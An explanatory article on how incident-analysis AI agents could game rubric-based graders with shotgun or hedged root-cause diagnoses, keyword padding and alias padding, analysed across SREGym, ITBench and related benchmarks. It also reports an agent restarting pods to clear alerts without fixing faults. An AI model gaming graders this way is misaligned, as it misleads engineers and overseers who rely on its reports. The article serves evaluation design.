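# Shotgun diagnoses and hedged root causes as exploits of incident-analysis rubrics

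## What a shotgun diagnosis is and why a rubric can pay for it

An incident is an event in which an online service breaks or slows down enough for its users to notice. The engineers who run the service get it working again and look for the root cause, the fault that started the trouble. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, defines a root cause as a defect in software or in the way people work whose repair gives confidence that the same thing will not happen again in the same way. Symptoms are the problems that users notice or dashboards show. Error pages on a website are a symptom, and if they appear because the database servers refuse connections, that refusal is nearer the cause. The boundary depends on which system an engineer is responsible for, so slow database reads are a symptom to the engineer who runs the database and a cause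 to the engineer whose website is waiting for it.

After a serious incident, the team writes a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes this as a written record of the incident, its impact, the steps people took to end it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up work that should prevent a repeat. If the recorded cause is wrong, the follow-up work will target the wrong problem. Companies now give part of the search for the cause, known as root-cause analysis, to AI agents. These agents are language models that query a system's logs, performance measurements and request records, then write a diagnosis in prose.

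Grading that prose requires a ground truth, the cause that counts as the right answer. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for such agents, injects faults into a running system, so the cause is known from the start. Real incidents can also be used once responders have established what happened. *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* (Barton) describes how the monitoring company Datadog stores each incident's root cause, such as a container that the system killed for running out of memory, along with a snapshot of the signals available at the time. The agent has to diagnose the incident from those signals without seeing the stored cause.

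Grading a diagnosis by exact match against a label is simple but works badly. Clark and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for it because the labels are often ambiguous and overlap, so agents that had found the right cause lost credit for describing it differently. The alternative is a judge, a second language model that compares the diagnosis with the ground truth and decides whether it meets each criterion in a rubric. The criteria are usually weighted. Datadog grades its own agent's conclusions with a judge that scores several criteria, and aligns the scores with human judgments before deciding pass or fail. Judges are useful because they tolerate differences of wording, but that tolerance also lets a loosely worded or overlong diagnosis earn credit that it would not get from an exact match.

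The judge's verdicts can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a training program has the model (called the policy) produce answers, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for medical and scientific questions. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a judge checked them against a rubric made for that prompt, and in one version of the method the reward was computed from the weights of the criteria each answer met. The training used group relative policy optimization, a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that compares the answers to one prompt with each other. This method makes an answer more likely if it scored above the group's average, even if the answer is bad, and less likely if it scored below.

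That leaves room for reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found it in models trained on medical and science rubrics. There appears to be no published experiment in which an incident-analysis agent trained against a rubric judge learned to write shotgun diagnoses. The case for expecting this in incident analysis rests on the arithmetic of the rewards and on results from other fields.

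### A failed checkout and three ways to collect credit

Suppose a shop's checkout fails. Checkout depends on payment, cart, shipping, currency conversion and a handful of other services, and the fault began in exactly one of them. After investigating, the agent gives the payment service a 40% chance of being the origin, cart 25%, shipping 15%, currency 10%, and all the others together 10%. It can write a focused report that names only payment, or a shotgun report that names payment, cart, shipping and currency. The focused report has a 40% chance of including the true cause and the shotgun report has a 90% chance, although both rest on the same evidence.

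A shotgun diagnosis, the plainest form of the problem, lists many candidate causes so that one of them matches the ground truth. A hedged root cause is subtler. It gives a single conclusion, worded so that several different faults would each match. For example, "a degraded dependency in the checkout path" fits a fault in any of the four services. It also names no false cause, so a criterion that counts false causes would not penalize it.

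A report that covers every component starts from the system diagram instead of a set of suspicions. It gives each service a paragraph, healthy or not, and assigns each some part in the failure. Engineers who build these benchmarks call this error over-attribution, which means blaming components that did not contribute to the fault. If the rubric has criteria for both, such a report can earn credit for naming the origin of the failure and for naming the services it reached later.

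Keyword padding means adding terms that a rubric is likely to contain, such as "connection pool exhaustion" or "retry storm", without the analysis they stand for. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards for medical advice, edited existing answers and measured how the reward changed. The reward rose when an edit named a concrete item without analysing it, but not when it named only the general topic. If incident rubrics work the same way, padding would have to be specific to raise the score, and "database problems" would score lower than "connection pool exhaustion".

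### Lists that belong in a report

Many good diagnoses name more than one cause. An agent might give payment a 40% chance of being the cause and cart 25%, and say which log would settle the question. That answer names half the causes on the shotgun list, but the reader also learns how sure the agent is and where to look first. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which tests agents on faults in heavy-vehicle software, sensibly records the rank of the first acceptable hypothesis, because a correct one at rank two or three still solves the case but requires more verification.

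*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) applies top-k accuracy, a common measure for ranked answers, to cloud incidents, checking only whether the true cause is among the first k hypotheses. An agent that ranked the checkout candidates by probability would score 40% on average at k = 1 and 80% at k = 3. A top-3 score gives credit for naming three causes, but every agent has the same limit of three, and the top-1 score alongside it shows whether the agent put them in a useful order. A diagnosis in free prose can name any number of causes unless the rubric sets a limit.

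Some incidents have several causes. Google's example is an outage that came from too little automation, software that crashed on malformed input, and poor testing of the script that generated the configuration. Each could be a root cause on its own, and each needs fixing. Clark and colleagues deliberately build such incidents. In one, a hotel-booking application has a very short timeout and allows 30 retries per request. Under heavy load, a brief burst of processor stress makes requests time out together, and the retries keep the system down after the stress has ended. On their problems of this type, the agents named too few causes, and none identified both of the interacting components.

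To recognize a shotgun diagnosis, a judge has to check whether each named cause contributed to the incident and whether the agent had evidence for it, because length is a poor test. A judge that checks only whether a report names the payment service gives the same credit to the shotgun report, the ranked list and a careful account of two interacting faults.

### The summed reward and the break-even rule

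The usual way to turn a judge's verdicts into one number is a weighted sum. In the form that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

A rubric gives positive weights to presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something the rubric asks for, and negative weights to penalty criteria, which an answer meets by containing something undesirable. The formula then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Mahmoud and colleagues use a variant that gives credit for each penalty avoided and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a given rubric, this shifts and rescales every answer's raw sum in the same way, so the answers keep their order.

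When a rubric score is a sum, each criterion contributes its weight times the probability of meeting it to the expected score, and meeting it earns the same points however much effort it took. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that it is rational to target the criteria that take the least effort. In a diagnosis, adding another service to the list takes a few words, while working out which service failed takes an investigation that may not succeed.

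Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing maximises the expected score on an exam where a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Their exam questions accept only one answer, such as a single date for a birthday, whereas a free-text diagnosis can include several guesses and get credit for the best of them.

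The natural remedy is to charge for wrong guesses, and how much to charge is a matter of simple algebra. Let a true cause earn 1 and each false cause cost c. (A rubric that gives four points for the true component and takes away one for each false component has c = 0.25.) Naming a candidate whose probability is p gains 1 with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p:

expected gain = p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c

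The gain is positive when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) derives this threshold for a model that chooses between answering one question and abstaining. The threshold also applies to a list of causes because each name adds its own term to the expected score, so adding cart changes that score only by cart's term, whatever else the report names. The table applies it to the failed checkout, before any cut-off of the score at 0 or 1.

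| Penalty c | Break-even probability | Worth naming | Focused report, expected score | Shotgun report, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | everything | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 20% | payment and cart | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 50% | nothing | −0.20 | −2.20 |

With no penalty, naming any candidate that has a chance of being right raises the expected score, and a report that also listed the remaining services would be certain to score 1. At c = 0.25, the shotgun report has a lower expected score than the focused one, because naming shipping and currency now loses more points on average than it gains. The best report names payment and cart, for an expected score of 0.3125. At c = 1, a candidate needs more than a 50% chance of being right for naming it to raise the expected score. None reaches 50%, so the best report names nothing and scores 0. Too heavy a penalty therefore favors empty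 reports, even though an engineer would much rather read "probably payment" than nothing.

The focused report is the best option only if c is between one third and two thirds, and those limits apply only to this incident. If the evidence had put payment at 90% and no other service above 5%, any c from about 0.05 to 9 would have worked. If it had left five services at 20% each, no penalty would make naming just one the best choice. The agent should name all five if c is below 0.25 and none if it is above. He and colleagues object to fixed penalties in general because each represents only one attitude to risk, and incidents differ in how far the evidence narrows down the cause.

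How a rubric applies the penalty matters as much as the penalty's size. Suppose a single criterion, "blames a component that was not involved", deducts c once however many false causes the report names, so false causes after the first add no penalty. The focused report's expected score is then 0.4 − 0.6c. The shotgun report always names at least three false causes, so its expected score is 0.9 − c, which is higher until c reaches 1.25. If the rubric instead deducts c for each false cause, the shotgun report loses its lead at c = 0.2.

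Cutting scores off at zero also changes the results. If the rubric scores only the naming of causes, a wrong report can then do no worse than an empty one. At c = 1, the focused report's expected score is 0.40 instead of the −0.20 in the table, so guessing again scores better on average than submitting an empty report.

All of this describes a policy that maximises expected reward exactly, which training only approximates. He and colleagues found that the size of a penalty can have no effect under group relative policy optimization. This method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains just two distinct rewards, the result doesn't depend on the size of the gap between them. Suppose the true cause is payment and the policy has written eight reports. Six name only payment and score 1, and two also name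 cart and score 1 − c. After the division, the six get +0.58 and the two get −1.73, whether c is 0.05 or 1.

In the runs that He and colleagues examined, most groups had only one or two distinct rewards, and the trained model abstained about equally often whatever the penalty. They then removed the division and rescaled the rewards to keep training stable. As the accuracy demanded in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the new model's abstention rate rose from roughly 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from roughly 68% to 81%. So penalties can shape behaviour if training preserves their size. Each of these questions had one answer, whereas groups of free-text diagnoses would probably have more than two distinct scores, so the effect of the division may be weaker there.

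### Precision, recall and the F-score

Instead of pricing each name, a grader can score the whole set of causes in a report. Two fractions do most of the work:

precision = number of true causes named ÷ number of causes named

recall = number of true causes named ÷ number of true causes

If a report on Google's outage, which had three root causes, names four causes and two are correct, its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3. In an incident with a single cause, recall can only be 0 or 1. Naming another cause can raise recall but never lower it, while precision falls as the list grows. Scoring such an incident on recall alone is therefore equivalent to the c = 0 row of the table.

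The F-score combines the two, with a parameter beta (β) that sets their relative importance:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Precision and recall count equally at β = 1. A higher β gives more weight to recall, and a lower β gives more weight to precision. The report on Google's outage scores 0.57 at β = 1, 0.63 at β = 2 and 0.53 at β = 0.5. A grader will want a low β if they are worried about shotgun diagnoses, or a high β if they are worried about missed causes.

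An empty report's precision is undefined (zero divided by zero), and graders commonly set its F-score to 0. A report that names only false causes also gets 0. An empty report therefore never gets a higher F-score than a guess, though it can score higher under a heavy penalty for false causes. But an F-score also gives no credit to an agent that admits the evidence was too thin to name a cause.

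## SREGym: a nine-question checklist for a diagnosis

Clark and colleagues published SREGym's whole rubric for diagnoses, including the weights and the pass mark, so anyone can work out what a shotgun report would score on it. They released the benchmark in May 2026 with 90 problems, all on live systems. For each problem, SREGym starts an application, such as a web shop or a hotel-booking site, sends it user traffic, and then injects a fault. The applications run on Kubernetes, the standard software for running programs across a cluster of machines. Some faults are configuration mistakes, such as a wrong network port or a missing environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts). Others are lower-level, such as a disk that returns read errors.

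Clark and colleagues wanted real defects, and they criticise other benchmarks for using tools that kill processes or drop network packets, because the only way to repair that damage is to stop the tool. In half of the runs they also add noise, meaning short disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. Two randomly chosen kinds of noise appear every five minutes and last two minutes.

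An agent can observe the cluster and run commands on it. It first submits a diagnosis in free text, then tries to repair the system and submits again to signal that it has finished. It gets no feedback on the diagnosis before the second submission.

Clark and colleagues rejected exact labels because they fail correct answers. They also considered the method of ITBench, another suite of live incidents, which relies on an annotated graph of how each failure spread, but decided that annotating such graphs takes too much work and invites errors. They chose a judge with a checklist because earlier research had found that evaluators agree more often when they answer several narrow questions. They based the questions on experts' knowledge of incidents, whereas many other projects have a language model write them.

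### The nine questions

The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the ground truth, the agent's diagnosis and the checklist, and answers each question yes or no, with supporting evidence and a level of confidence. In substance, these are the questions that Clark and colleagues use:

| Dimension | Question | The answer is yes if the diagnosis… |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | D1-Q1 | names the component where the fault began |
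| | D1-Q2 | tells that origin apart from the failures it caused elsewhere |
| | D1-Q3 | avoids presenting a healthy component as the origin |
| Characterization | D2-Q1 | identifies the injected mechanism, such as a wrong port |
| | D2-Q2 | gives concrete details, such as the port number |
| | D2-Q3 | avoids a wrong or unrelated fault type |
| Scope | D3-Q1 | avoids blaming components that did not contribute |
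| | D3-Q2 | includes every component that the ground truth lists as contributing or affected |
| | D3-Q3 | describes the impact correctly |

Each dimension's score is the fraction of its three questions answered yes, and the total is the average of the three dimension scores, so each question is worth one ninth. A diagnosis passes if its total is at least 7/9, which means it can fail any two questions. Clark and colleagues chose this threshold so that no diagnosis could pass while missing an entire dimension, since that would limit its total to 6/9.

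Three questions directly penalize false causes. D1-Q3 and D3-Q1 cover components, and D2-Q3 covers fault types. D1-Q2 penalizes only some false causes. A report would fail it for blaming a service that broke only because payment broke, but might not fail it for blaming a healthy neighbouring service. The D3-Q1 penalty applies only once, so blaming ten uninvolved components lowers the score no more than blaming one.

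### Scoring the shotgun report by hand

The scores below come from applying the checklist by hand to the failed checkout, a test that Clark and colleagues do not report. They are based on the assumptions that payment is the true origin, that its fault is a wrong network port, and that any report mentioning the port gives the right number.

| Report | Questions answered no | Score | Result at 7/9 | Result if D3-Q1 is mandatory |
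|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment has a wrong port | none | 9/9 | pass | pass |
| Payment, cart, shipping and currency have a wrong port | D1-Q3, D3-Q1 | 7/9 | pass | fail |
| The same four services, each with a different fault type | D1-Q3, D2-Q3, D3-Q1 | 6/9 | fail | fail |
| Payment has a wrong port, too little memory or a bad password | D2-Q3 | 8/9 | pass | pass |
| "A degraded dependency in the checkout path" | D1-Q1, D1-Q2, D2-Q1, D2-Q2, D3-Q2 | 4/9 | fail | fail |
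| Blank | all but D1-Q3, D2-Q3, D3-Q1 | 3/9 | fail | fail |

The shotgun report passes if it attributes one correct fault type to all four services. It fails if it also names wrong fault types, because it then misses a third question. The checklist is therefore better at stopping an agent that does not know the fault type than one that does not know which service is faulty. It also allows hedging within a single component. A report can name payment alone, list three possible faults in it, and pass with 8/9. The vague hedge does badly, mainly because a judge cannot find a component or a concrete detail in it.

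The score depends heavily on how the judge reads the questions. For D1-Q3, the judge must verify that the diagnosed component matches the fault's target. A lenient judge could find payment in the list of four, answer yes, and give the shotgun report 8/9. A strict judge could decide that a report naming four origins has not distinguished the origin from anything else, answer no to D1-Q2, and lower the score to 6/9.

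On the reading in the table, the agent has a strong incentive to write a shotgun report. Suppose it has established that the fault is a wrong port but not which service has it, and its probabilities for the services are the same as before. The focused report then has a 40% chance of passing, and the shotgun report has a 90% chance. Making D3-Q1 mandatory would cut the shotgun report's chance to zero and leave the focused report's at 40%.

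If D3-Q1 were mandatory, a diagnosis that correctly explains the payment fault but wrongly adds that cart contributed would fail, even though it now scores 8/9 and an engineer would probably find it useful. The judge would also have to decide whether "payment, or less likely cart" blames cart, and this is a kind of ranked answer that graders should want to keep. The report with three possible faults in payment would still pass unless D2-Q3 became mandatory too.

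SREGym keeps the weights and the pass mark in a configuration file, so gentler changes are possible. A pass mark of 8/9 would fail the four-service report, but it would also fail an honest diagnosis with two small omissions. Giving scope half the weight and the other dimensions a quarter each would put the four-service report at 0.75, just below the current pass mark of 7/9 (about 0.78). The diagnosis whose only mistake was to add cart would get 0.83 and pass. Changing the weights looks like the better option, though it depends on the judge answering no to both D1-Q3 and D3-Q1.

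### How closely the judge matches an expert

Clark and colleagues tested the judge on 100 diagnoses that agents had submitted. An expert in running such systems, who is also a co-author, graded the same diagnoses against the same ground truth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the expert on 95% of the verdicts. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

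kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with the expert was 0.90, which implies that the two would agree about 50% of the time by chance. Two other judges did somewhat worse with the same checklist. GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert on 85% of the verdicts (kappa 0.70), and Kimi K2.5 agreed on 88% (kappa 0.76).

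GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 agreed with each other on 97% of diagnoses. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the verdict depends mostly on the checklist and little on the choice of model. But the agreement includes 12 diagnoses on which both models departed from the expert. GPT-5.4 departed from the expert on 15 diagnoses and Kimi K2.5 on 12, and they differed from each other on only three, so all 12 of Kimi K2.5's departures must also have been GPT-5.4's. The kappa values don't show whether these shared departures were too lenient or too harsh.

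The more serious limit is the sample. The submissions came from agents trying to diagnose a fault, so the agreement is good evidence about ordinary diagnoses but weak evidence about reports written to collect points. If few of the 100 listed four suspects with one fault type, the judge could mishandle every such report and still reach a kappa of 0.90. A better test for such reports would add false components to correct diagnoses and measure how often the verdict changed.

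### Agents that stopped at the first anomaly

The agents in the evaluation mostly had the opposite fault. Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for incident work, with both Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. They also tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each pairing of agent and model attempted every problem three times with noise and three times without. The share of correct diagnoses ranged from 38.1% (Stratus with Kimi K2.5, with noise) to 72.6% (Claude Code, without noise). Noise lowered the share for every pairing, by about ten percentage points for all but the weakest.

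Clark and colleagues read the agents' steps and found that every agent settled on the first plausible anomaly. In one problem, the web shop's frontend was missing an environment variable. Stratus focused on another service's low memory limit, although low limits were normal in this application, and Claude Code focused on the request-tracing system. Neither agent inspected the frontend in any run.

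In another problem, an invalid database password crashed a service that depended on the database. Agents often attributed the crash to a memory shortage. In one run, the agent mentioned the password-setting command several times as a possible cause, then submitted only the memory explanation. Listing both explanations would have earned it some credit for the true one, but also a no on D2-Q3 for the false one.

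Results were even worse for incidents with two interacting causes. In the one run where Codex found the resource limit that kept a system overloaded, it dismissed the misconfigured application as a side effect. In another problem, a memory-management setting made programs pause to clean up memory far too often. The agent never looked at that setting. It saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services, concluded that someone had added 150 milliseconds of network latency in each direction, and proposed repairs to a network rule that did not exist.

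On the faulty-disk problem, none of the nine noise-free runs by Stratus, Claude Code and Codex scored above 0.22, or two questions out of nine. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy user traffic or poor error handling in the application. By the hand count above, a blank report would have scored 3/9 because it names no cause. A confident wrong diagnosis can therefore score lower than a blank report, although both fail.

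Clark and colleagues tested these models as released and did not train any of them with the checklist. Their results are strong evidence that current agents need to consider more hypotheses, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would write after thousands of rounds of training that rewarded longer lists.

### Repair as a check on the diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis can still meet a rubric, but a system's recovery can be tested directly. SREGym tests it with programs instead of a language model, checking that the fault is gone, that user requests succeed again and that the cluster is healthy. These tests would also be an excellent check on the diagnosis if repair depended on knowing the cause.

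Successful repair depends only partly on a correct diagnosis. Across all conditions, repair succeeded in 68–89% of the runs with a correct diagnosis and in 22–62% of the runs with a wrong one. The table gives the results without noise. The last column is the share of runs in which both diagnosis and repair succeeded, divided by the share in which repair succeeded.

| Agent | Correct diagnoses | Repair succeeds after a correct diagnosis | Repair succeeds after a wrong diagnosis | Successful repairs that followed a correct diagnosis |
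|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% | 70% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% | 68% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% | 80% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 76.2% | 34.6% | 84% |

A successful repair is weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis when the agent is good at repairing systems it has misunderstood. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 diagnoses correctly 61.5% of the time overall and 70% of the time when its repair works. For Stratus with Kimi K2.5, the rate rises from about 40% to 68%.

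Clark and colleagues saw this happen in two ways. Sometimes the agent recognized a symptom and applied a familiar remedy without knowing the cause. At other times it noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

Stratus is well equipped for this kind of search because it undoes a failed repair before trying another, up to nine times (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *STRATUS*). On 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark, it succeeded on 69.2% with this method and on 15.4% with a single attempt. A shotgun diagnosis would suit such an agent, since a list of four suspects gives it four repairs to try. Requiring both a passing diagnosis and a successful repair would therefore not rule out shotgun diagnoses. However, SREGym takes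 the diagnosis before the repair, so the agent cannot try every repair first and then name the cause whose repair worked.

ITBench provides the clearest case of repair without diagnosis. Chen and colleagues found that in eight of its 18 repair problems, restarting a failing pod, the small unit in which Kubernetes runs a program, made the injected fault disappear because the fault injector did not recognize the new pod. Stratus exploited this by restarting the failing pods one at a time. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work in practice, especially against lasting faults such as misconfigurations and defective hardware. Clark and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Stratus, count these restarts as reward hacking because a generic restart loop clears the alert without fixing the defect. In their own repair tests, they check the live system instead of the alerts and hide the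 fault injectors from the agent.

Restarting something without understanding the fault is sometimes legitimate. Chen and colleagues note that engineers may move work off a faulty machine or reverse a recent change long before anyone knows the root cause, and that they usually look for the cause afterwards. Users want the service back, and a repair test directly measures whether the agent restored it. It would be odd to fail an agent for doing so quickly, but a repair test cannot replace a test of the diagnosis.

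A successful repair would be more informative if each attempt counted against the agent. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), another benchmark for these agents, counts every call that changes the system toward a measure of intervention risk, but doesn't count calls that only read data. For some of the calls that change the system, such as changing a feature flag, the agent must cite an incident it has already reported. An agent that restarted each suspect on a long list would have a high intervention risk.

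### SREGym as a training environment

Clark and colleagues want to use SREGym to train agents. They presented it at a conference in May 2026 as a "live training ground", and their paper calls reinforcement learning a clear next step. SREGym has 3,623 workable fault-target pairs, each of which could become a training episode, and its 90 problems use only 2.5% of them. Companies already care about the scores. Clark and colleagues note that Datadog reported SREGym results when it released its Scout 1.0 model. Sugue (2026), in *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks*, reports that Datadog trained Scout for incident investigations, partly to make them cheap enough to run more often.

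*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) let an agent learn from SREGym's verdicts by rewriting its own tools and instructions, without changing the model's weights. The agent worked through 21 incidents with feedback on whether it had been correct, then 20 new ones without feedback. The new incidents came from the same families of faults but on different applications. The agent's median diagnosis time was 53 seconds, compared with 81 for the same agent without the ability to rewrite itself. Its cost per incident was 35% lower, and its correctness was about the same.

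The agent had built a tool that collects unhealthy pods, configuration anomalies and suspicious log lines in one step, and it used this tool first on each new incident. This is a sensible way to investigate, but it could also supply names for a shotgun report. Krentsel and colleagues measured speed, cost and correctness, not how many causes the diagnoses named. The agent also had only 21 incidents to learn from, which gave it far fewer chances to discover a weakness in the checklist than a policy would have in reinforcement learning.

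Anyone who trains on SREGym must choose whether to reward the pass or the score out of nine. In the wrong-port example, the shotgun report passes 90% of the time and the focused report 40%. Rewarding the score narrows the gap. Suppose a report that misses payment still gets 4/9 for describing the port and the impact correctly. The focused report's expected score is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4/9, or 0.67, and the shotgun report's is 0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 4/9, or 0.74. If the judge is strict about D1-Q2, the shotgun report's expected score drops to 0.64, slightly below the focused report's.

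## ITBench and OpenRCA 2.0: scoring the set of components blamed

SREGym's judge has to work out from prose which components a diagnosis blames. A grader can instead ask the agent to list those components and compare its list with the components that were at fault. Order doesn't matter, so both lists are sets and can be scored with precision and recall. ITBench (2025), IBM's open-source suite of IT tasks for agents, grades incident diagnoses this way.

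*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge's instructions in full. In the paper's experiments, the agent studies a saved snapshot of an incident and writes a structured file. The file lists the Kubernetes objects involved, each under a name such as otel-demo/Deployment/ad, and says whether each one was a contributing factor. Only contributing factors count as blamed. The agent is told to use that label only for an object whose failure no other listed cause explains. If a payment failure breaks checkout, only payment gets the label. A report can therefore discuss every service in the shop without blaming them all.

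### From names to a score

The judge first matches each name in the report to an entity in the ground truth. Each ground-truth entity has a kind, such as pod, and a filter, a pattern the name must fit. Kubernetes adds a generated suffix to pod names, so the filter for the load generator, a program that imitates customers, accepts "load-generator-" followed by anything. The judge may not infer a match from an object's position in the chain of failures, so a phrase like "a degraded dependency in the checkout path" fits no filter and gets no credit.

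One logical service usually appears in Kubernetes as several objects: the pod that runs the program, a Deployment that keeps the right number of pods running, and a Service that gives other programs a stable address for it. The ground truth groups these objects as aliases, and if any member of a group is a root cause, blaming any other member also counts as correct.

The judge then checks whether each blamed object matches a true cause and calculates precision, recall and F1.

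A separate score covers the reasoning. For each true cause the agent found, the judge compares the agent's account of what went wrong with the ground truth. An equivalent account gets 1, one with a key detail missing or imprecise gets 0.5, and a wrong or absent one gets 0. For example, if a particular feature flag in a particular configuration file caused the incident, "configmap updated" gets 0.5. The reasoning score is the average of these marks.

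False causes lower only F1, not the reasoning score. In the wrong-port example, the agent can give all four suspects the same explanation and get a full reasoning score whenever one of them is the true cause. The expected reasoning score is then 0.90 for the shotgun report and 0.40 for the focused one.

### Names that match too easily

In one ITBench incident, a configuration change makes the load generator send far too much traffic, which overloads the shop's frontend. An agent that blames the load generator's Service gets credit because the Service is an alias of the pod. In the ground truth, however, the Service only receives the traffic that the pod produces. The answer therefore directs an engineer to a related component but away from the setting that somebody changed.

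Listing several aliases of a correct component can also raise a report's precision without removing any false names. The judge is told to count each alias group once when calculating recall, but not when calculating precision, which is the number of correct names divided by the number of all names. Suppose payment caused an incident, and its pod, Deployment and Service are aliases. A report that blames the payment pod and the cart pod has a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. Adding payment's Deployment and Service raises precision to 3/4 and F1 to 0.86, although the report still blames cart. Counting each group once for precision as well would fix this.

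*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) has looser rules. It requires an exact match on the faulty component's name, except in network attacks, where it accepts either end of the connection. For the type of fault, worth 40% of the total score, it searches the agent's stated reason for keywords from the ground truth and gives full credit for any match. An agent that has identified the right component but not the fault could pad its reason with keywords, such as "memory, disk, port or password", and collect those points.

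Partial credit for near misses can be exploited in a different way. *CTBench* (2026), which tests agents on telecom networks, includes a similarity measure based on the network's layout so that researchers can analyse near misses. That use is sensible, but training on such a measure could reward agents for naming a central component. In the failed checkout, checkout itself is directly connected to every suspect. If naming a direct neighbour of the true cause scored half a point, blaming checkout would always score 0.50, compared with an expected 0.40 for blaming payment.

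### What another name is worth

The table below uses the failed checkout again, with the same probabilities (payment 40%, cart 25%, shipping 15%, currency 10%). The agent blames the services in that order, and exactly one service is at fault. Any-match scoring gives 1 if the blamed set contains a true cause. Exact-set scoring gives 1 only if the blamed set matches the set of true causes. Precision at full recall gives 0 if the report misses any true cause and otherwise gives the report's precision.

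| Services blamed | Any match | F1 | F-score, β = 0.5 | Precision at full recall | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Payment, cart | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Payment, cart, shipping | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Payment, cart, shipping, currency | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0 |

Any-match scoring pays for every additional name, as a rubric with no penalty does. F1 stops the four-name report but still pays for a second name. To see why, note that with one true cause and k names, a report that includes the cause has

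F = (1 + β²) ÷ (β² + k)

If p₁ is the probability of the likeliest candidate and p₂ that of the next, adding the second name raises the expected score when

p₂ > p₁ ÷ (1 + β²)

At β = 1, the second candidate must be more than half as likely as the first. Cart meets this threshold, since 25% is more than half of 40%. At β = 0.5, the second candidate must be more than 80% as likely as the first, which here means more than 32%, so cart falls short.

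A fixed penalty sets the same probability threshold for naming any component, whereas the F-score's threshold depends on how likely the other candidates are. If five services are each 20% likely to be the root cause, expected F1 rises with every service named, from 0.20 for one to 0.33 for all five. One of Jha and colleagues' prompts tells the agent to make its most educated guess if it has found no root cause, which is good advice under F1 because an empty report never scores higher than a guess.

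Averaging F1 with ITBench's reasoning score would undo much of F1's penalty for naming extra components. In the wrong-port example, the expected average is 0.40 for the focused report and 0.63 for the four-name report. Jha and colleagues report the two scores separately. For a single reward, multiplying them is probably better than averaging them.

Their results also illustrate how much recall alone can hide. They built an agent in which an ordinary program decides which component to examine next and a language model labels each one as an origin, a symptom or healthy. They ran it three times on each of 35 incidents. Counting success in at least one run, GPT-5.1 and Mistral Large both reached a recall of 91.4%, but their F1 scores were 88.9% and 76.6% respectively, because Mistral Large blamed more objects that had caused nothing.

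Counting a diagnosis as successful if at least one of several runs succeeds is a kind of any-match score, with the guesses spread over several reports. Jha and colleagues prefer to measure whether most runs succeed, because checking a diagnosis on a live system can mean attempting a risky repair. When they tested a more conventional agent, the difference between the two measures ranged from 14 percentage points with Gemini 3 Flash to 32 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

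Metrics don't always follow the rule their names suggest. *NetCause* (2026), a method for diagnosing large networks, reports "exact match accuracy", but the top hypothesis only has to match one of the true causes. It also calculates precision by dividing the number of correct causes in the list by the list's length or the number of true causes, whichever is smaller. With one true cause, a list of three that includes it then gets a precision of 1 instead of 1/3. This does little harm when comparing methods that all return ranked lists of the same length. If it were used to reward an agent that chooses its own list length, the agent could add false names without penalty. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes the same weakness in the joint accuracy score of TRAIL, a benchmark for locating errors in the records of AI agents. The score measures only recall, so the paper also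 reports an F1 score.

### A stricter rule in ITBench-AA

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) scores precision at full recall on 59 incidents, with three attempts at each. When an incident has one cause, adding a second guess never raises the expected score, because the second candidate would have to be more likely than the first.

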